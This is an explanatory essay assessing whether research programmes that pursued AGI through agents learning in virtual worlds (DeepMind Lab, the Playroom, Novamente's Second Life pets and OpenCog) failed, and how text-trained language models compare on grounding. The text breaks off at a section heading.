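# Did the bet on embodied agents in virtual worlds as the path to AGI fail?

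## What was bet, by whom, and what would count as failure

From about 2007 to 2021, several research groups expected artificial general intelligence to come first from programs that learned by acting in simulated worlds. One company was building trainable pets for the online world Second Life. Others built mazes and playgrounds of blocks and ramps, where programs learned to score points by trial and error. Models that learned to predict human text then overtook all of these projects. But the expectation combined several claims, and some could fail without the others failing.

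Goertzel (2007), in *A.I. Meets the Metaverse*, used chess to distinguish artificial general intelligence (AGI) from narrow AI. A narrow chess program, however strong, cannot apply any of its strategy to shogi, whereas a general system could handle kinds of problem that were new to it. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) adopted a more practical test from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, under which AI reaches human level when machines can do most of the tasks that people do for pay. *DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016), from the London laboratory DeepMind, used Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of general intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The mathematical version is roughly an average of the reward that a system earns across all possible environments, with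 more weight on those that a short program can describe.

The choice of definition matters because it can affect what researchers look for. Nilsson's definition doesn't specify how a machine must acquire its abilities. Legg and Hutter's is framed in terms of goals and environments, so a researcher who adopts it will naturally look for a large supply of environments.

### Agents, worlds and bodies

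An agent is a program that observes a situation, acts, and observes the result. A virtual world is software that keeps track of a place and the things in it, and updates them whenever an agent or a person acts there. Second Life is a virtual world full of people, whereas DeepMind Lab, which DeepMind built from the engine of the shooting game Quake III Arena, has none.

"Embodiment" has three senses in this literature. In the strictest, it means having a physical body, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued AI needed. A wider sense includes virtual embodiment, in which an agent senses and acts through a simulated body or viewpoint. Murray Shanahan, whose laboratory built a virtual test course of rooms, boxes and walls, says in Imperial College London's *Living in a virtual world* that embodiment "can be in a games world". In the loosest sense, any loop of action and feedback counts. OpenAI's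 *Universe* (2016) announced a platform on which an agent received the pixels of a computer screen and operated a virtual keyboard and mouse. An agent editing a spreadsheet this way has no body, but its edits change what it observes next. By that standard, a language model that fills in forms in a web browser is also embodied, so anyone who claims that embodiment has failed or been vindicated should say which sense they mean.

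Beattie and colleagues gave two reasons for using simulation instead of the real world. Robots are expensive, and they have to train in real time. On an ordinary desktop computer with a graphics card, one of DeepMind Lab's maze levels ran at nearly 1,000 low-resolution frames per second. Goertzel also thought virtual bodies were a better use of most researchers' time than robots. According to IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary of one of his talks, virtual worlds also make it easier for many researchers to work together.

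### Two kinds of training

Suppose an agent is in a maze that contains an apple. The simulator sends the agent an image of the view ahead. The agent's neural network turns the image into a probability for each possible action (go forward, turn left, turn right), and the program uses those probabilities to pick one. The simulator then moves the agent and returns a new image and a reward, which is 1 if the agent has reached the apple and 0 otherwise. Then the loop repeats. DeepMind Lab works much like this. The game pauses after each observation until the agent acts, and the reward is slightly positive for an apple, strongly positive for a melon and slightly negative for a lemon.

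Training tries to make the discounted return as large as possible:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an apple reached on the fifth action gives a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, while one reached on the tenth gives 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The shorter route therefore scores higher, without any instruction to hurry. Over many attempts, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to higher returns more probable, a process called reinforcement learning.

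An agent trained from scratch begins with random actions. OpenAI described the standard procedure as letting agents "twitch randomly through tens of millions of trials". If no early attempt reaches the apple, every return is zero and the algorithm has nothing to strengthen.

A language model learns from a different signal. Take the sentence "The apple fell from the tree" and hide the last word. The model receives the first five words and assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. (Real models work with fragments of words, but the principle is the same.) The training program looks up the word that the human writer in fact used and computes the loss:

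loss = −log p(next word)

If the model gave "tree" a probability of 0.5, the loss is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. With a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6, and with a probability of 1, it is zero. The program adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to other words through a vast body of text. This process, called pretraining, comes before any training for particular tasks.

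In pretraining, a language model gets a correction at every word, and the correction contains the right answer. Reward may come rarely, and it doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. But the agent in the maze affects its own data. By going left it finds out what is on the left, and it may discover a route that no human has ever described. A language model's outputs in pretraining don't change the text it learns from.

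### Six claims

The bet on virtual worlds comes apart into six claims.

- The grounding claim is that understanding requires acting in a world. A system that learned words only from other words would, on this view, have no way to connect them with things.
- The teaching claim is that people can raise an artificial mind inside a shared virtual world, by showing it things, rewarding it and correcting it.
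- The reward claim is that pursuing reward from scratch in rich worlds is enough to produce intelligence.
- The breadth claim is that training on enough varied tasks produces ability that carries over to new tasks and worlds.
- The speed claim is that virtual-world agents would reach general intelligence before any other approach did.
- The safety claim is that developers can teach agents good values in virtual worlds, and test them there before release.

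Nobody need have held all six, and none of the three main groups did.

Goertzel's company Novamente, which was working with the Electric Sheep Company on virtual animals, favored virtual worlds for teaching, speed and safety. Goertzel called them a possible "golden path" to advanced AI and expected the first powerful nonhuman intelligences to live in them. His main argument was that a baby AI lacks a really rich body and the inborn biases of a human brain, but in a commercial virtual world it could learn from thousands or millions of people. He also thought it would grow up as part of human society, and that such minds would welcome humanity if people "build them right and teach them right".

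Goertzel was more cautious about grounding than this enthusiasm might suggest. *Post-Embodied AI* (Goertzel, 2004) had traced much of human thought and language back to the body, but the 2007 essay calls embodiment "very useful though probably not strictly necessary" for AGI. Goertzel also did not hold the reward claim. When a reader objected in a comment under the essay that it assumed simple behaviourism, Goertzel replied that children learn language by a mixture of reinforcement, imitation and correction, with some inborn bias. As for breadth, Goertzel's idea of AGI included the ability to carry knowledge into new domains, but the plan relied on human teachers to produce that ability rather than on a huge stock of varied tasks.

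DeepMind's researchers took nearly the opposite approach. They held the grounding claim in a strong form: Beattie and colleagues wrote that a potentially large fraction of intelligence comes directly from the richness of the environment and "is unlikely to arise without it". Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, recalls in *The Infinity Machine* that he doubted language models for this reason, and calls this the first thing he misjudged. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) combined the reward and breadth claims. It presented XLand, a generator of game worlds. The aim was to train agents that could play games they had never encountered. They trained from scratch and without data from human players, which left no room for the teaching claim. DeepMind held only part of the safety claim. Google DeepMind (2024) described games as ideal places to "safely test"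 AI, which is a much weaker claim than that an agent can be raised to have good values.

In his chapter of *Architects of Intelligence*, Demis Hassabis calls games "just our training domain" for algorithms meant to work on real problems.

In its first years, OpenAI believed above all in breadth. When it announced Universe, it set the goal of a single agent that could use its past experience to master unfamiliar environments quickly, and called this a "major step towards general intelligence". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, gave MIT Technology Review much the same reason for building Universe. OpenAI also relied on reward, but its researchers found recordings of human play extremely useful for giving agents a sensible start before reinforcement learning. In the Universe announcement, OpenAI did not argue that understanding needs a body or discuss teaching agents values.

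Universe was only one of OpenAI's bets. The technical goals that OpenAI (2016) had published that June included a single agent that could play many games, a household robot, and an agent that could follow and discuss instructions in ordinary language. Adams and colleagues had hedged similarly. Their seven scenarios for measuring progress towards AGI include learning video games and attending a virtual preschool, but also working through the grade-school reading curriculum, which needs no virtual body.

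The speed claim was a comparison with particular rivals. Goertzel was arguing mainly against the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected AGI to come from scanning and emulating human brains. Beattie and colleagues compared virtual worlds with robots. Neither text discusses predicting written language as a competitor. The closest thing to a comparison with language prediction, the eventual winner, is a remark by Jack Clark, who worked on Universe. In *Issue 19* of the newsletter Import AI, Clark (2016) suggested that the new strategic battleground in AI was environments and computation "rather than static datasets", a category that includes large collections of text.

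Goertzel's essay appeared in October 2007, and the workshop behind the roadmap of Adams and colleagues met in October 2009. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 1* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2014) still proposed a path through embodied learning. In June 2016 DeepMind (2016) reported human-level play on almost all of its Atari games. Universe and the DeepMind Lab paper appeared within ten days of each other that December. OpenAI released the text-trained model GPT-3 in 2020, DeepMind presented XLand in July 2021, and ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Google DeepMind introduced Genie 2, which generates playable worlds, in December 2024. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a successor on 27 October 2026, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) reported its opening to subscribers on 18 November.

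### Four meanings of "failed"

The bet fails most plainly if one of its claims is false, and each claim needs its own test. A system that understood language without ever having acted in a world would refute the grounding claim as DeepMind's researchers put it, but not Goertzel's weaker claim that a body helps. The breadth claim is false if agents do well on the tasks they trained on but badly on held-out tasks, which researchers kept out of training. The safety claim is false if good conduct in the virtual world does not last outside it. Some claims may never have had a proper trial. If the millions of teachers never turned up, the teaching claim is untested, not false.

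A method can also stop improving, so that scores on held-out tasks level off even as researchers add worlds, tasks and computing power. This is a finding about a particular way of training at a particular scale. A claim can survive it, since a better algorithm might raise the scores again, but anyone who thinks so then has to show it.

If another route to AGI is faster, the speed claim is false, because it was about which route would get there first. That would settle very little about the other five claims. Even if a model pretrained on text became the first AGI, varied tasks in virtual worlds might still produce ability that carries over, only later or with more resources. Goertzel put a rough date on one part of the forecast, saying that successes in virtual worlds might begin to turn AI research away from narrow systems and towards AGI within three to seven years of 2007, which means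 between 2010 and 2014.

Finally, people may stop paying for the work. This failure is the easiest to observe but the weakest evidence against the idea, since a company can drop a sound idea because a rival product sells better, or keep funding a poor one for years. Funding can also resume after it stops. Google now calls Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to AGI, though TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* disputes this on the ground that making convincing fake worlds does not amount to understanding the real one.

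## Whether understanding language requires acting in a world

The grounding claim began as an argument about human minds, well before anyone built an agent to test it. To support the use of virtual worlds, it needs three premises:

- Symbols that a system defines only by other symbols have no meaning for that system.
- Sensing and acting can give symbols meaning, and nothing else can.
- Simulated sensing and acting will do.

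If these are all true, a program that has only read text does not understand it, while a program with a virtual body might.

### The dictionary and the zebra

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unknown characters with more unknown characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad pointed out that cryptologists can decipher unknown scripts because they already have a first language and experience of the world. He added in a footnote that having all of Chinese literature would not help the learner either. Thirty years later, language models in pretraining were in more or less the same position as this learner.

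Harnad was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering one string of characters with another. The replies could pass for a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. In both Searle's example and Harnad's, the symbols lack intrinsic meaning, which *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) defines as meaning that does not depend on how anyone outside the system interprets it. The paper notes that Searle's criticism covers neural networks, whereas Harnad's covers only symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Language models are neural networks, so strictly speaking Harnad's argument doesn't apply to them. But the networks Harnad had in mind learned from sensory input paired with names. A network that receives only text is in much the same position as the learner with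 the dictionary, which is why people still make the argument. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches that text is ungrounded, like other symbols.

In Harnad's remedy, seeing horses leaves a learner with internal copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, which are enough to judge whether two horses look alike. With feedback, the learner then picks out the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name of that category. If the learner acquires "stripes" in the same way, someone can explain that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and the learner could then recognise a zebra at first sight. The word "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes". On this theory, only a basic set of words needs to be grounded directly in the senses, and the rest can be defined through language.

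Action plays almost no part in this account. Harnad set motor skills aside in a footnote, though he expected them to matter as much as perception. Rodney Brooks made the stronger case for acting. His *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991) described mobile robots that ran unsupervised in ordinary offices. Several processes ran side by side in each robot, connecting perception directly to action, with no central part that built up a description of the office and reasoned about it. On Brooks's account, such a robot has no inner symbols in need of meaning. Müller's *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2007) objected that these robots had as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that their lack of central control set them apart. Either way, getting around an office is very different from understanding a sentence, so the robots were weak evidence about language.

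The premise about simulation was just as open to dispute. Brooks wanted agents to have physical bodies. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research. It proposed running agents in operating systems and databases, which are real environments but much cheaper to experiment with. In 2004, Goertzel thought that simulated worlds could ground relational concepts and teach an agent to control itself, but that they were too simple to replace perception of the real world.

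### Necessary, or only helpful

The second premise makes a body necessary, whereas Goertzel thought only that it helps. In the 2004 essay, he argued that a body is useful for acquiring knowledge that people use easily but can hardly put into words. Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, gave 14 senses of the word "in", and Goertzel thought that none of them quite captured its essential meaning. A system with a body would remember thousands of cases of one thing being in another and could compare new cases with them. He therefore recommended "impure embodiment", which combined a body with conversation and as much ready-made knowledge as the designers could load in. In Norm Nason's interview *Ben Goertzel* (2007), he explained that virtual worlds addressed only how to teach such a system, not its architecture, its way of storing knowledge or its learning methods.

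Goertzel's doubts about text alone were practical, and one of them proved wrong. He conceded that the Internet already contained the common sense an AI needed, but only implicitly. He argued that a program would need a sophisticated understanding of language to extract it, and would already need common sense to understand language that well. Goertzel hoped to break this circle with a database of facts in simple English. Pretraining broke it differently, because a model can start guessing the next word with no understanding and learn language and common sense together.

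### Teaching words in simulated rooms

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues at DeepMind, including Demis Hassabis, took the stronger position that an agent's understanding of language "must be grounded and embodied".

In their basic experiment, the agent stood in a DeepMind Lab room at an equal distance from two objects and received a one-word instruction. The word could be a shape, a colour, a pattern or a comparison such as "larger". The agent got a reward of 1 for walking to the matching object and selecting it, and −1 for selecting the other. There were 59 words, and a run could last up to 640 million time steps.

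The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. It began to learn once the researchers added prediction tasks, including predicting the next image from the current image and the agent's action, and predicting the instruction word from what was in view. So even this grounded learner depended on prediction, the kind of signal used to train language models, though it predicted images as well as words.

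The agent's vocabulary was small, but it learned new words faster once it knew some. It learned "larger" and "smaller" on ten shapes, including balls and guitars, and applied them almost perfectly to five shapes it had not practised on. It applied "lighter" and "darker" to new colours less reliably. To learn to fetch an object from a room with a particular floor colour, the agent had to work through four lessons of increasing difficulty. Hermann and colleagues report learning curves instead of a single success rate, and the curves average the best five of 16 settings, so they show how well the method could do with good settings.

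For richer language, DeepMind turned to human examples. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, its Interactive Agents Group (2020) built the Playroom, a set of randomly arranged rooms full of toys and furniture, and recorded pairs of people playing in it. One player, the setter, saw a prompt such as "Ask the other player to bring you one or more objects", looked around, and typed an instruction in their own words. The other player, the solver, carried it out. The group collected 610,608 of these episodes, about two years of interaction by its own count. The episodes lasted 55 seconds on average and used a vocabulary of about 550 words.

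If an untrained agent succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a person has to watch about a thousand attempts before there is anything to reward. The group therefore started from imitation, and the agent learned partly by copying the recorded players. It also practised following instructions, some replayed from the recordings and some given by a copy of itself, and received a reward when a second network classified its behaviour as a person's.

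Human judges then decided whether the solver had done what the setter asked. An agent trained only to copy the recordings succeeded 20% of the time. The full method reached 57% on replayed instructions and 59% with a live human setter, compared with more than 90% for human solvers. The agent could also combine what it knew. The group removed all 23,000 episodes with an orange duck but kept other orange things and other ducks. An agent trained on the remaining episodes could still lift an orange duck on request, and name its colour, almost as well as one trained on everything.

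Each doubling of the data produced roughly the same gain, and the group expected more data to close much of the gap with people. But collecting more data required more people to play, since nobody had a ready-made archive of embodied behaviour comparable to the text on the Internet. A follow-up, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), moved to a larger "Playhouse" of connected rooms and kept imitation as the starting point.

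These experiments support the premise about simulation, at least for words about objects in rooms. They can't show that a body is necessary, because neither compared its agent with a model that had learned from text. Results from a Playroom control agent that received no images hint that some language use doesn't require seeing the room. The agent completed only 2% of instructions as a solver, but as a setter it gave valid instructions 18% of the time, since many requests make sense in almost any room full of toys.

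### What a model can learn from text alone

*Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) cites evidence that even simple statistics about which words occur near each other recover some properties of maps. But a model might link Paris with France through a shallow shortcut. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou et al., 2021) raises this problem and studies colour instead, because the relations between colour words come from perception.

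In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) devised a stricter test. They gave text-only models small worlds described in text. They represented a direction as a grid of zeros with a single 1, so a 1 in the top right corner meant "northeast". They represented a colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue. They showed the model labelled examples, such as grids for north and east, and then asked it to name a grid for south or west. For colours, the examples were mostly shades of red and the questions were about shades of blue.

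A model could pass by remembering web pages that list colour codes, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the worlds, which moved every name to a new place but kept the relations between the names the same. A person told that east is "north" will infer that west is "south", and a model that has learned the relations should do the same. In a further control, they assigned the names at random, which left no relations to use. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3, the largest model they tested, on concepts missing from the examples.

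| Concepts | Original world | Rotated world | Random world | Guessing among the right kind of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The scores are low even with generous marking, which counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". But rotation hardly hurt GPT-3, while random names did, as we would expect if the model had learned how the concepts relate. The smaller models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters against GPT-3's 175 billion, mostly did no better than guessing on directions, so whatever GPT-3 had learned from text came with scale.

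The board game Othello allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers know exactly what world produced the data. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-style model to predict a legal next move from a list of earlier moves. Each move was one of 60 symbols, one for each playable square. The training data didn't include the rules or any description of the board. Othello also has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them.

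Researchers look for a board inside such a model by training a probe, a small separate program that predicts the state of each square from the network's internal activity. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the same trained model represented the board linearly, which means that weighted sums of the internal values are enough to read it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for the board in seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board layout, with up to 99% accuracy on a test that used no labelled examples, and the features they learned were very similar.

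Othello is an easy case in one respect, because a list of moves determines the position of every disc, while a description of a kitchen leaves out most of the kitchen. The result shows that learning to predict symbols can produce a model of what they describe, but the modest scores Patel and Pavlick reported are better evidence of how much of the ordinary world can be learned from text.

Hassabis had once doubted language models, but opinion at DeepMind changed during these years. By December 2020, its Interactive Agents Group called the results of large text models "sometimes astonishing", though it doubted that bigger models and more data would be enough for general intelligence.

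### Borrowed grounding

Defenders of the grounding claim can reply, with good reason, that a language model's grounding would come from the people who wrote its training text. Those people had bodies with which they had seen red things and walked north, and their writing reflects that experience. The words in a book similarly depend on what its writers and readers already know. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes a conversation with GPT-4, Harnad distinguished direct grounding, through the senses and movement, from indirect grounding, through words.

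The reply that language models borrow what embodied people learned is right about where the information came from. But if a model can borrow that knowledge, it need not act in a world itself, and that requirement was the part of the claim that mattered to anyone building AGI. The Othello model needed only data whose patterns depended on a board. Its training games consisted of legal moves chosen at random, so it had no embodied people to borrow from.

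GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as before, even though the usual links between words and things were wrong there. This counts against the idea that a model merely repeats the links in its training text. GPT-3 still needed the examples in the prompt, because it could not have learned from its training where "north" lay in a rotated grid. This reverses the order in Harnad's zebra example, in which a learner first attaches a few words to the world and then builds the rest from descriptions. GPT-3 had learned the relations between words first, and a few examples then attached some of them to a new setting. For an engineer, that takes much less work than training an agent from scratch in a simulated room.

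However, the worlds in these tests were still made of text, and knowing how directions relate is different from being able to walk somewhere. Language models without further training control simulated bodies badly. Experience of objects also seems to help with learning what one can do with them. *Grounding and Distinguishing Conceptual Vocabulary Through Similarity Learning in Embodied Simulations* (2023) cites work in which three-dimensional and interactive data were better than flat images for learning this. That fits Goertzel's claim that a body is useful, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary.

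One can still argue that a language model's words have no intrinsic meaning, however well it uses them, and no test score could refute this. But it need not trouble an engineer. Harnad wrote in a footnote to his paper that, strictly speaking, symbol grounding is a problem for people who want to model the human mind, not for AI in general. If symbols alone produced all the performance that AI researchers wanted, he argued, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He did, however, expect grounding to improve performance in robotics and machine vision.

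## Virtual animals taught by people in Second Life

Novamente's virtual dogs were the most direct attempt to act on the teaching claim. In 2007 and 2008 the company wrote software that let a person teach a dog in an online world tricks that the programmers had not planned. Pets in commercial games couldn't learn this way. In Nintendogs, for example, the designers had written every trick in advance, and the dog made fewer mistakes with training until it performed the stored version.

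One of Goertzel's arguments for online worlds was that they made perception easier. A robot that learns by watching a person needs computer vision good enough to pick out the person's legs from any angle. According to *Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), a reposted magazine report from March 2008, a program in Second Life received the three-dimensional coordinates of everything around it, so it could recognise legs by their geometry. Goertzel told UgoTrade in 2007 that the worlds would also supply the many teachers his plan relied on. Novamente planned to pool its pets' learning on its own servers. Once one dog had mastered a trick, the others would learn it more easily, so small amounts of teaching from many owners would add up. Novamente also hoped that people would pay for such pets, and that the games industry would then fund research into general intelligence, which few others would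 pay for.

### A lesson in fetching

In March 2008, at the first conference on artificial general intelligence, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues proposed a teaching method that combined imitation, reinforcement and correction (*An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*). The teacher demonstrates a behaviour, rewards or scolds the animal's attempts, and can step in to change what it is doing. *Engineering General Intelligence, Part 2* (Goertzel, Pennachin and Geisweiller, 2013) includes part of a script that the team wrote to guide the training sessions, with two human-controlled characters, Bob and Jill, and a dog called Fido.

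Bob tells Fido that he is going to teach it to play fetch with Jill. He announces that the game has started and throws a stick, and Jill plays the dog's part by bringing it back. Bob then announces that the game is over and tells Fido to try. The software uses these announcements to distinguish the demonstration from Fido's attempt.

Fido brings back the first stick, and Bob says "Good dog!" Fido might have learned to fetch the stick Bob threw, or just any stick. Bob next throws the stick towards a second one, and Fido returns with the wrong one. Bob says no. He and Jill then repeat the demonstration with the second stick nearby, which rules out the idea that any stick will do. On the last throw, Fido picks the right stick over two others and some junk.

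Bob could teach the trick without Jill, but Fido would then need more attempts on average, because he would have to work out which of Bob's actions belonged to the teacher and which to the dog.

Correction is useful for teaching a command such as "stay". If the dog starts to get up, the teacher says "sit" and the dog sits down again. The software has to treat this "sit" as a correction, not as part of the trick. The corrected behaviour then becomes another example, and the software penalises the part of its program that made the dog get up. This was mostly a plan. Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that they had not yet experimented extensively with correction in their animals, so the results come mainly from imitation and reward.

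The pets could also learn without being taught. Novamente gave them drives such as hunger and thirst, along with some random exploration. The software then searched its record of past events for actions that tended to come before a drive was satisfied. A dog might learn to touch its bowl when a person walked in, because this made food more likely. Goertzel described this as rudimentary communication by gesture and hoped it would eventually lead to language.

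### How the software found the trick

The software represented each trick as a small program. For fetching a ball, it was:

`and_seq(goto(ball) grab(ball) goto(owner) drop)`

This program makes the dog go to the ball, grab it, go to its owner and drop it. The learning problem was to find this program among all those the dog could run.

If the dog learned to fetch by trying one program after another and having its owner judge each, it would need more attempts than any owner would sit through. A verdict of "good" or "bad" carries at most one bit of information, so ten verdicts can distinguish at most 1,024 behaviours. With its default settings, the software examined 653 candidate programs before it found the one for fetching. Goertzel and colleagues regarded the need for so many attempts as a problem for any learning algorithm, and they used the demonstrations to get around it.

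The software tested most candidate programs in a private simulation called CogSim, without anyone having to watch. It scored each one by how closely the simulated dog's behavior matched the teacher's demonstration. Then it made small changes to the best candidate, scored the results, and repeated the process from the best program it had not yet explored. This is a form of hillclimbing, a search that takes small steps towards a better score. The owner's praise then served as a check on the dog's behavior in the virtual world.

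CogSim worked well for moving around and handling objects, but it was unreliable for behaviour involving people or other animals because the team had not built realistic models of either. This was a serious gap, since the project aimed to develop a mind through interaction with people.

Similarity alone is a poor guide to what a teacher means. In a trick called the triple kick, the dog should kick three times with its left leg if a stick is near the ball, and three times with its right leg otherwise. A long list of actions might match the demonstrations quite closely and still miss the rule about the stick. The software therefore favoured short programs:

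fitness = similarity × exp(−a × log(b × A + e) × L)

Here L is the length of the program, A is the number of different symbols it could use, and e is about 2.718. The strength of the penalty depends on a and b, which were 0.03 and 0.34 by default. If ten symbols are available, the fetching program, which contains eight symbols counting repeats, has a fitness of about 0.65 for a perfect match. A program of 16 symbols that matches just as well gets 0.42.

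A filter also removed facts that hardly changed during the lesson. Suppose a bird is near the owner in only 1% of the recorded moments. The software measured how much a fact varied by its entropy:

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Here p is the proportion of moments in which the fact is true. With natural logarithms, H is about 0.06 for the bird and 0.69 for a fact true half the time. The default threshold was 0.1, so the software would ignore the bird. This is usually sensible, but not if the owner was trying to teach the dog to bark at birds.

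Nil Geisweiller, main author of the book's chapter on this search, tested it on three tricks. In the third, the double dance, the dog had to switch between two dances depending on the owner's last action and stop when told. The table gives the search times that Goertzel and colleagues reported.

| Search settings | Fetch | Triple kick | Double dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 5 seconds | 21 seconds | 4 seconds |
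| No filter on facts | 4 minutes | no solution | over an hour |
| No penalty for length | over an hour | over an hour | 4 seconds |
| Demonstrated actions added as building blocks | 0.4 seconds | 0.15 seconds | 4 seconds |

The default times are short enough for a game, and Geisweiller reported that every trick the team had tried took seconds or minutes without further tuning. But the times depended heavily on the settings. With the building blocks switched on, lowering the setting a from 0.03 to 0.025 raised the time for the double dance from four seconds to 56 minutes. The team had also tuned the penalty using two of the three test tricks, fetching and the triple kick.

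These results support a modest version of the teaching claim. A person could show a virtual dog something new, and the dog could work out a rule that explained the demonstration. However, the programmers had supplied all the pieces, and the dog learned how to arrange them. In these tests, "grab" and "tap dance" were each a single ready-made action.

Goertzel and his co-authors thought that everyday human situations would require programs of dozens to hundreds of symbols, compared with eight for fetching. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with length, so they did not expect hillclimbing to find programs that long. For harder problems, they were counting on another search method and the rest of a much larger design.

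### OpenCog and its missing parts

That design was OpenCog, an open-source framework that Hart and Goertzel presented at the same 2008 conference. The software that ran the pets, the PetBrain, became one part of it. OpenCog's main components were:

- The Atomspace, a shared store of knowledge in the form of nodes and links. It held separate nodes for the word "ball", for the general idea of a ball, and for each ball the dog had seen.
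- Probabilistic Logic Networks, which drew conclusions from uncertain statements.
- MOSES, the search method for harder programs. It built a statistical model of which features went together in good programs, then used the model to generate new ones. It was slower than hillclimbing, and might take a few minutes on a problem.
- Economic attention allocation, which gave pieces of knowledge a kind of currency, so that the system spent its computing time on the ones that seemed important.

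Goertzel expected these parts to work much better together than separately, an idea he called cognitive synergy. Each kind of learning runs into a combinatorial explosion, where the possibilities multiply faster than a computer can check them. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) describes the hope that each part could help the others overcome these explosions. For instance, logic might rule out a whole family of programs before MOSES tested them.

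In *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues described a working version of the PetBrain that could hold simple conversations in English. If someone told the dog, "From here I can see a tree and a ball," and then, "Grab it," a standard method for interpreting pronouns would try the tree first. The PetBrain had information that dogs can't grab trees, so it chose the ball. When asked what was next to the tree, it could answer that the red ball was. It replied, "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it," when it found an answer but couldn't turn it into a sentence.

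This is a good small example of how having a body can help with language. But the software used an existing parser, and programmers had written many of the rules that turned sentences into knowledge and back, so the dog had not learned its English from its owners. Goertzel and colleagues called some of these rules a stopgap and said a powerful system would have to learn them from experience.

The team also had not connected the PetBrain to the probabilistic logic or the attention system. The dog could answer a question only if it had directly seen or heard the answer. It couldn't guess who owned a ball from the kinds of things each person usually owned. The talking dog therefore did not really test cognitive synergy, because it still lacked most of the parts that were supposed to help each other.

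### A preschool for machines

A system's ability to learn to fetch doesn't show how far it is from human-level intelligence. In *AGI Intelligence Testing* (September 2008), Goertzel argued that human-level AI is fairly easy to recognise once it has been built, but that progress along the way is much harder to measure. The Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, is little help with an early system. It requires an adult's knowledge, as *Paper Summary*, a university review of the preschool proposal, points out.

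Bugaj and Goertzel (2009), in *AGI Preschool*, proposed to teach and test early systems in an environment modelled on a preschool, which developers could build in an online virtual world. A young child doesn't know much, but already learns many different kinds of things. A preschool would therefore favour a broad learner over a program that was very good at one trick. It would also let the same people teach a system and watch its progress. (At the 2008 conference, the two had also presented a paper on stages of ethical development in such systems, as the AGI-08 (2008) list of papers records.)

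The proposal had some influence. The virtual preschool reappeared in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, which acknowledges the preschool paper as a forerunner "in a limited sense". But a preschool also needs a pupil that can take part in most of the activities, and the PetBrain could only do tricks and talk a little about what was in front of it.

### What was promised and what arrived

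In 2006 Goertzel gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", about a beneficial transition to machines far more intelligent than people. By 2008 the number in the title was nine. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he said seven years were left at the Singularity Summit of 2009. These forecasts all put the date at about 2016, though Goertzel said people would have to really try.

The condition makes it hard to use the forecast as evidence against the method. Nobody put a great deal of money or many researchers behind virtual-world AGI, so Goertzel can say that the ten years never properly began. But someone predicting a date also has to predict whether people will really try, and as a prediction of what would happen by 2016, the forecast was wrong.

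The pets were also late. Digital Trends' *AIs May Call Virtual Worlds Home* reported that they would be unveiled in Second Life in 2008, and the March 2008 magazine report also expected a release that year. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) still describes the PetBrain as software "to be launched" in a children's game in April 2010. The developers themselves ran the trick experiments described in the 2013 book, and they used Multiverse, a separate platform from Second Life, so the tests lacked the crowd of residents that had made Second Life attractive.

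The step from tricks to language was the most ambitious part of the plan. *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (2008) outlined a route from simple tricks and communicative acts to human-level conversation. That year, Goertzel spoke of virtual babies and parrots that would learn to talk. The team got as far as the dog with the parser. The 2013 book ended with a thought experiment about how a finished system might respond if asked to build something new out of blocks.

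### Why it stalled

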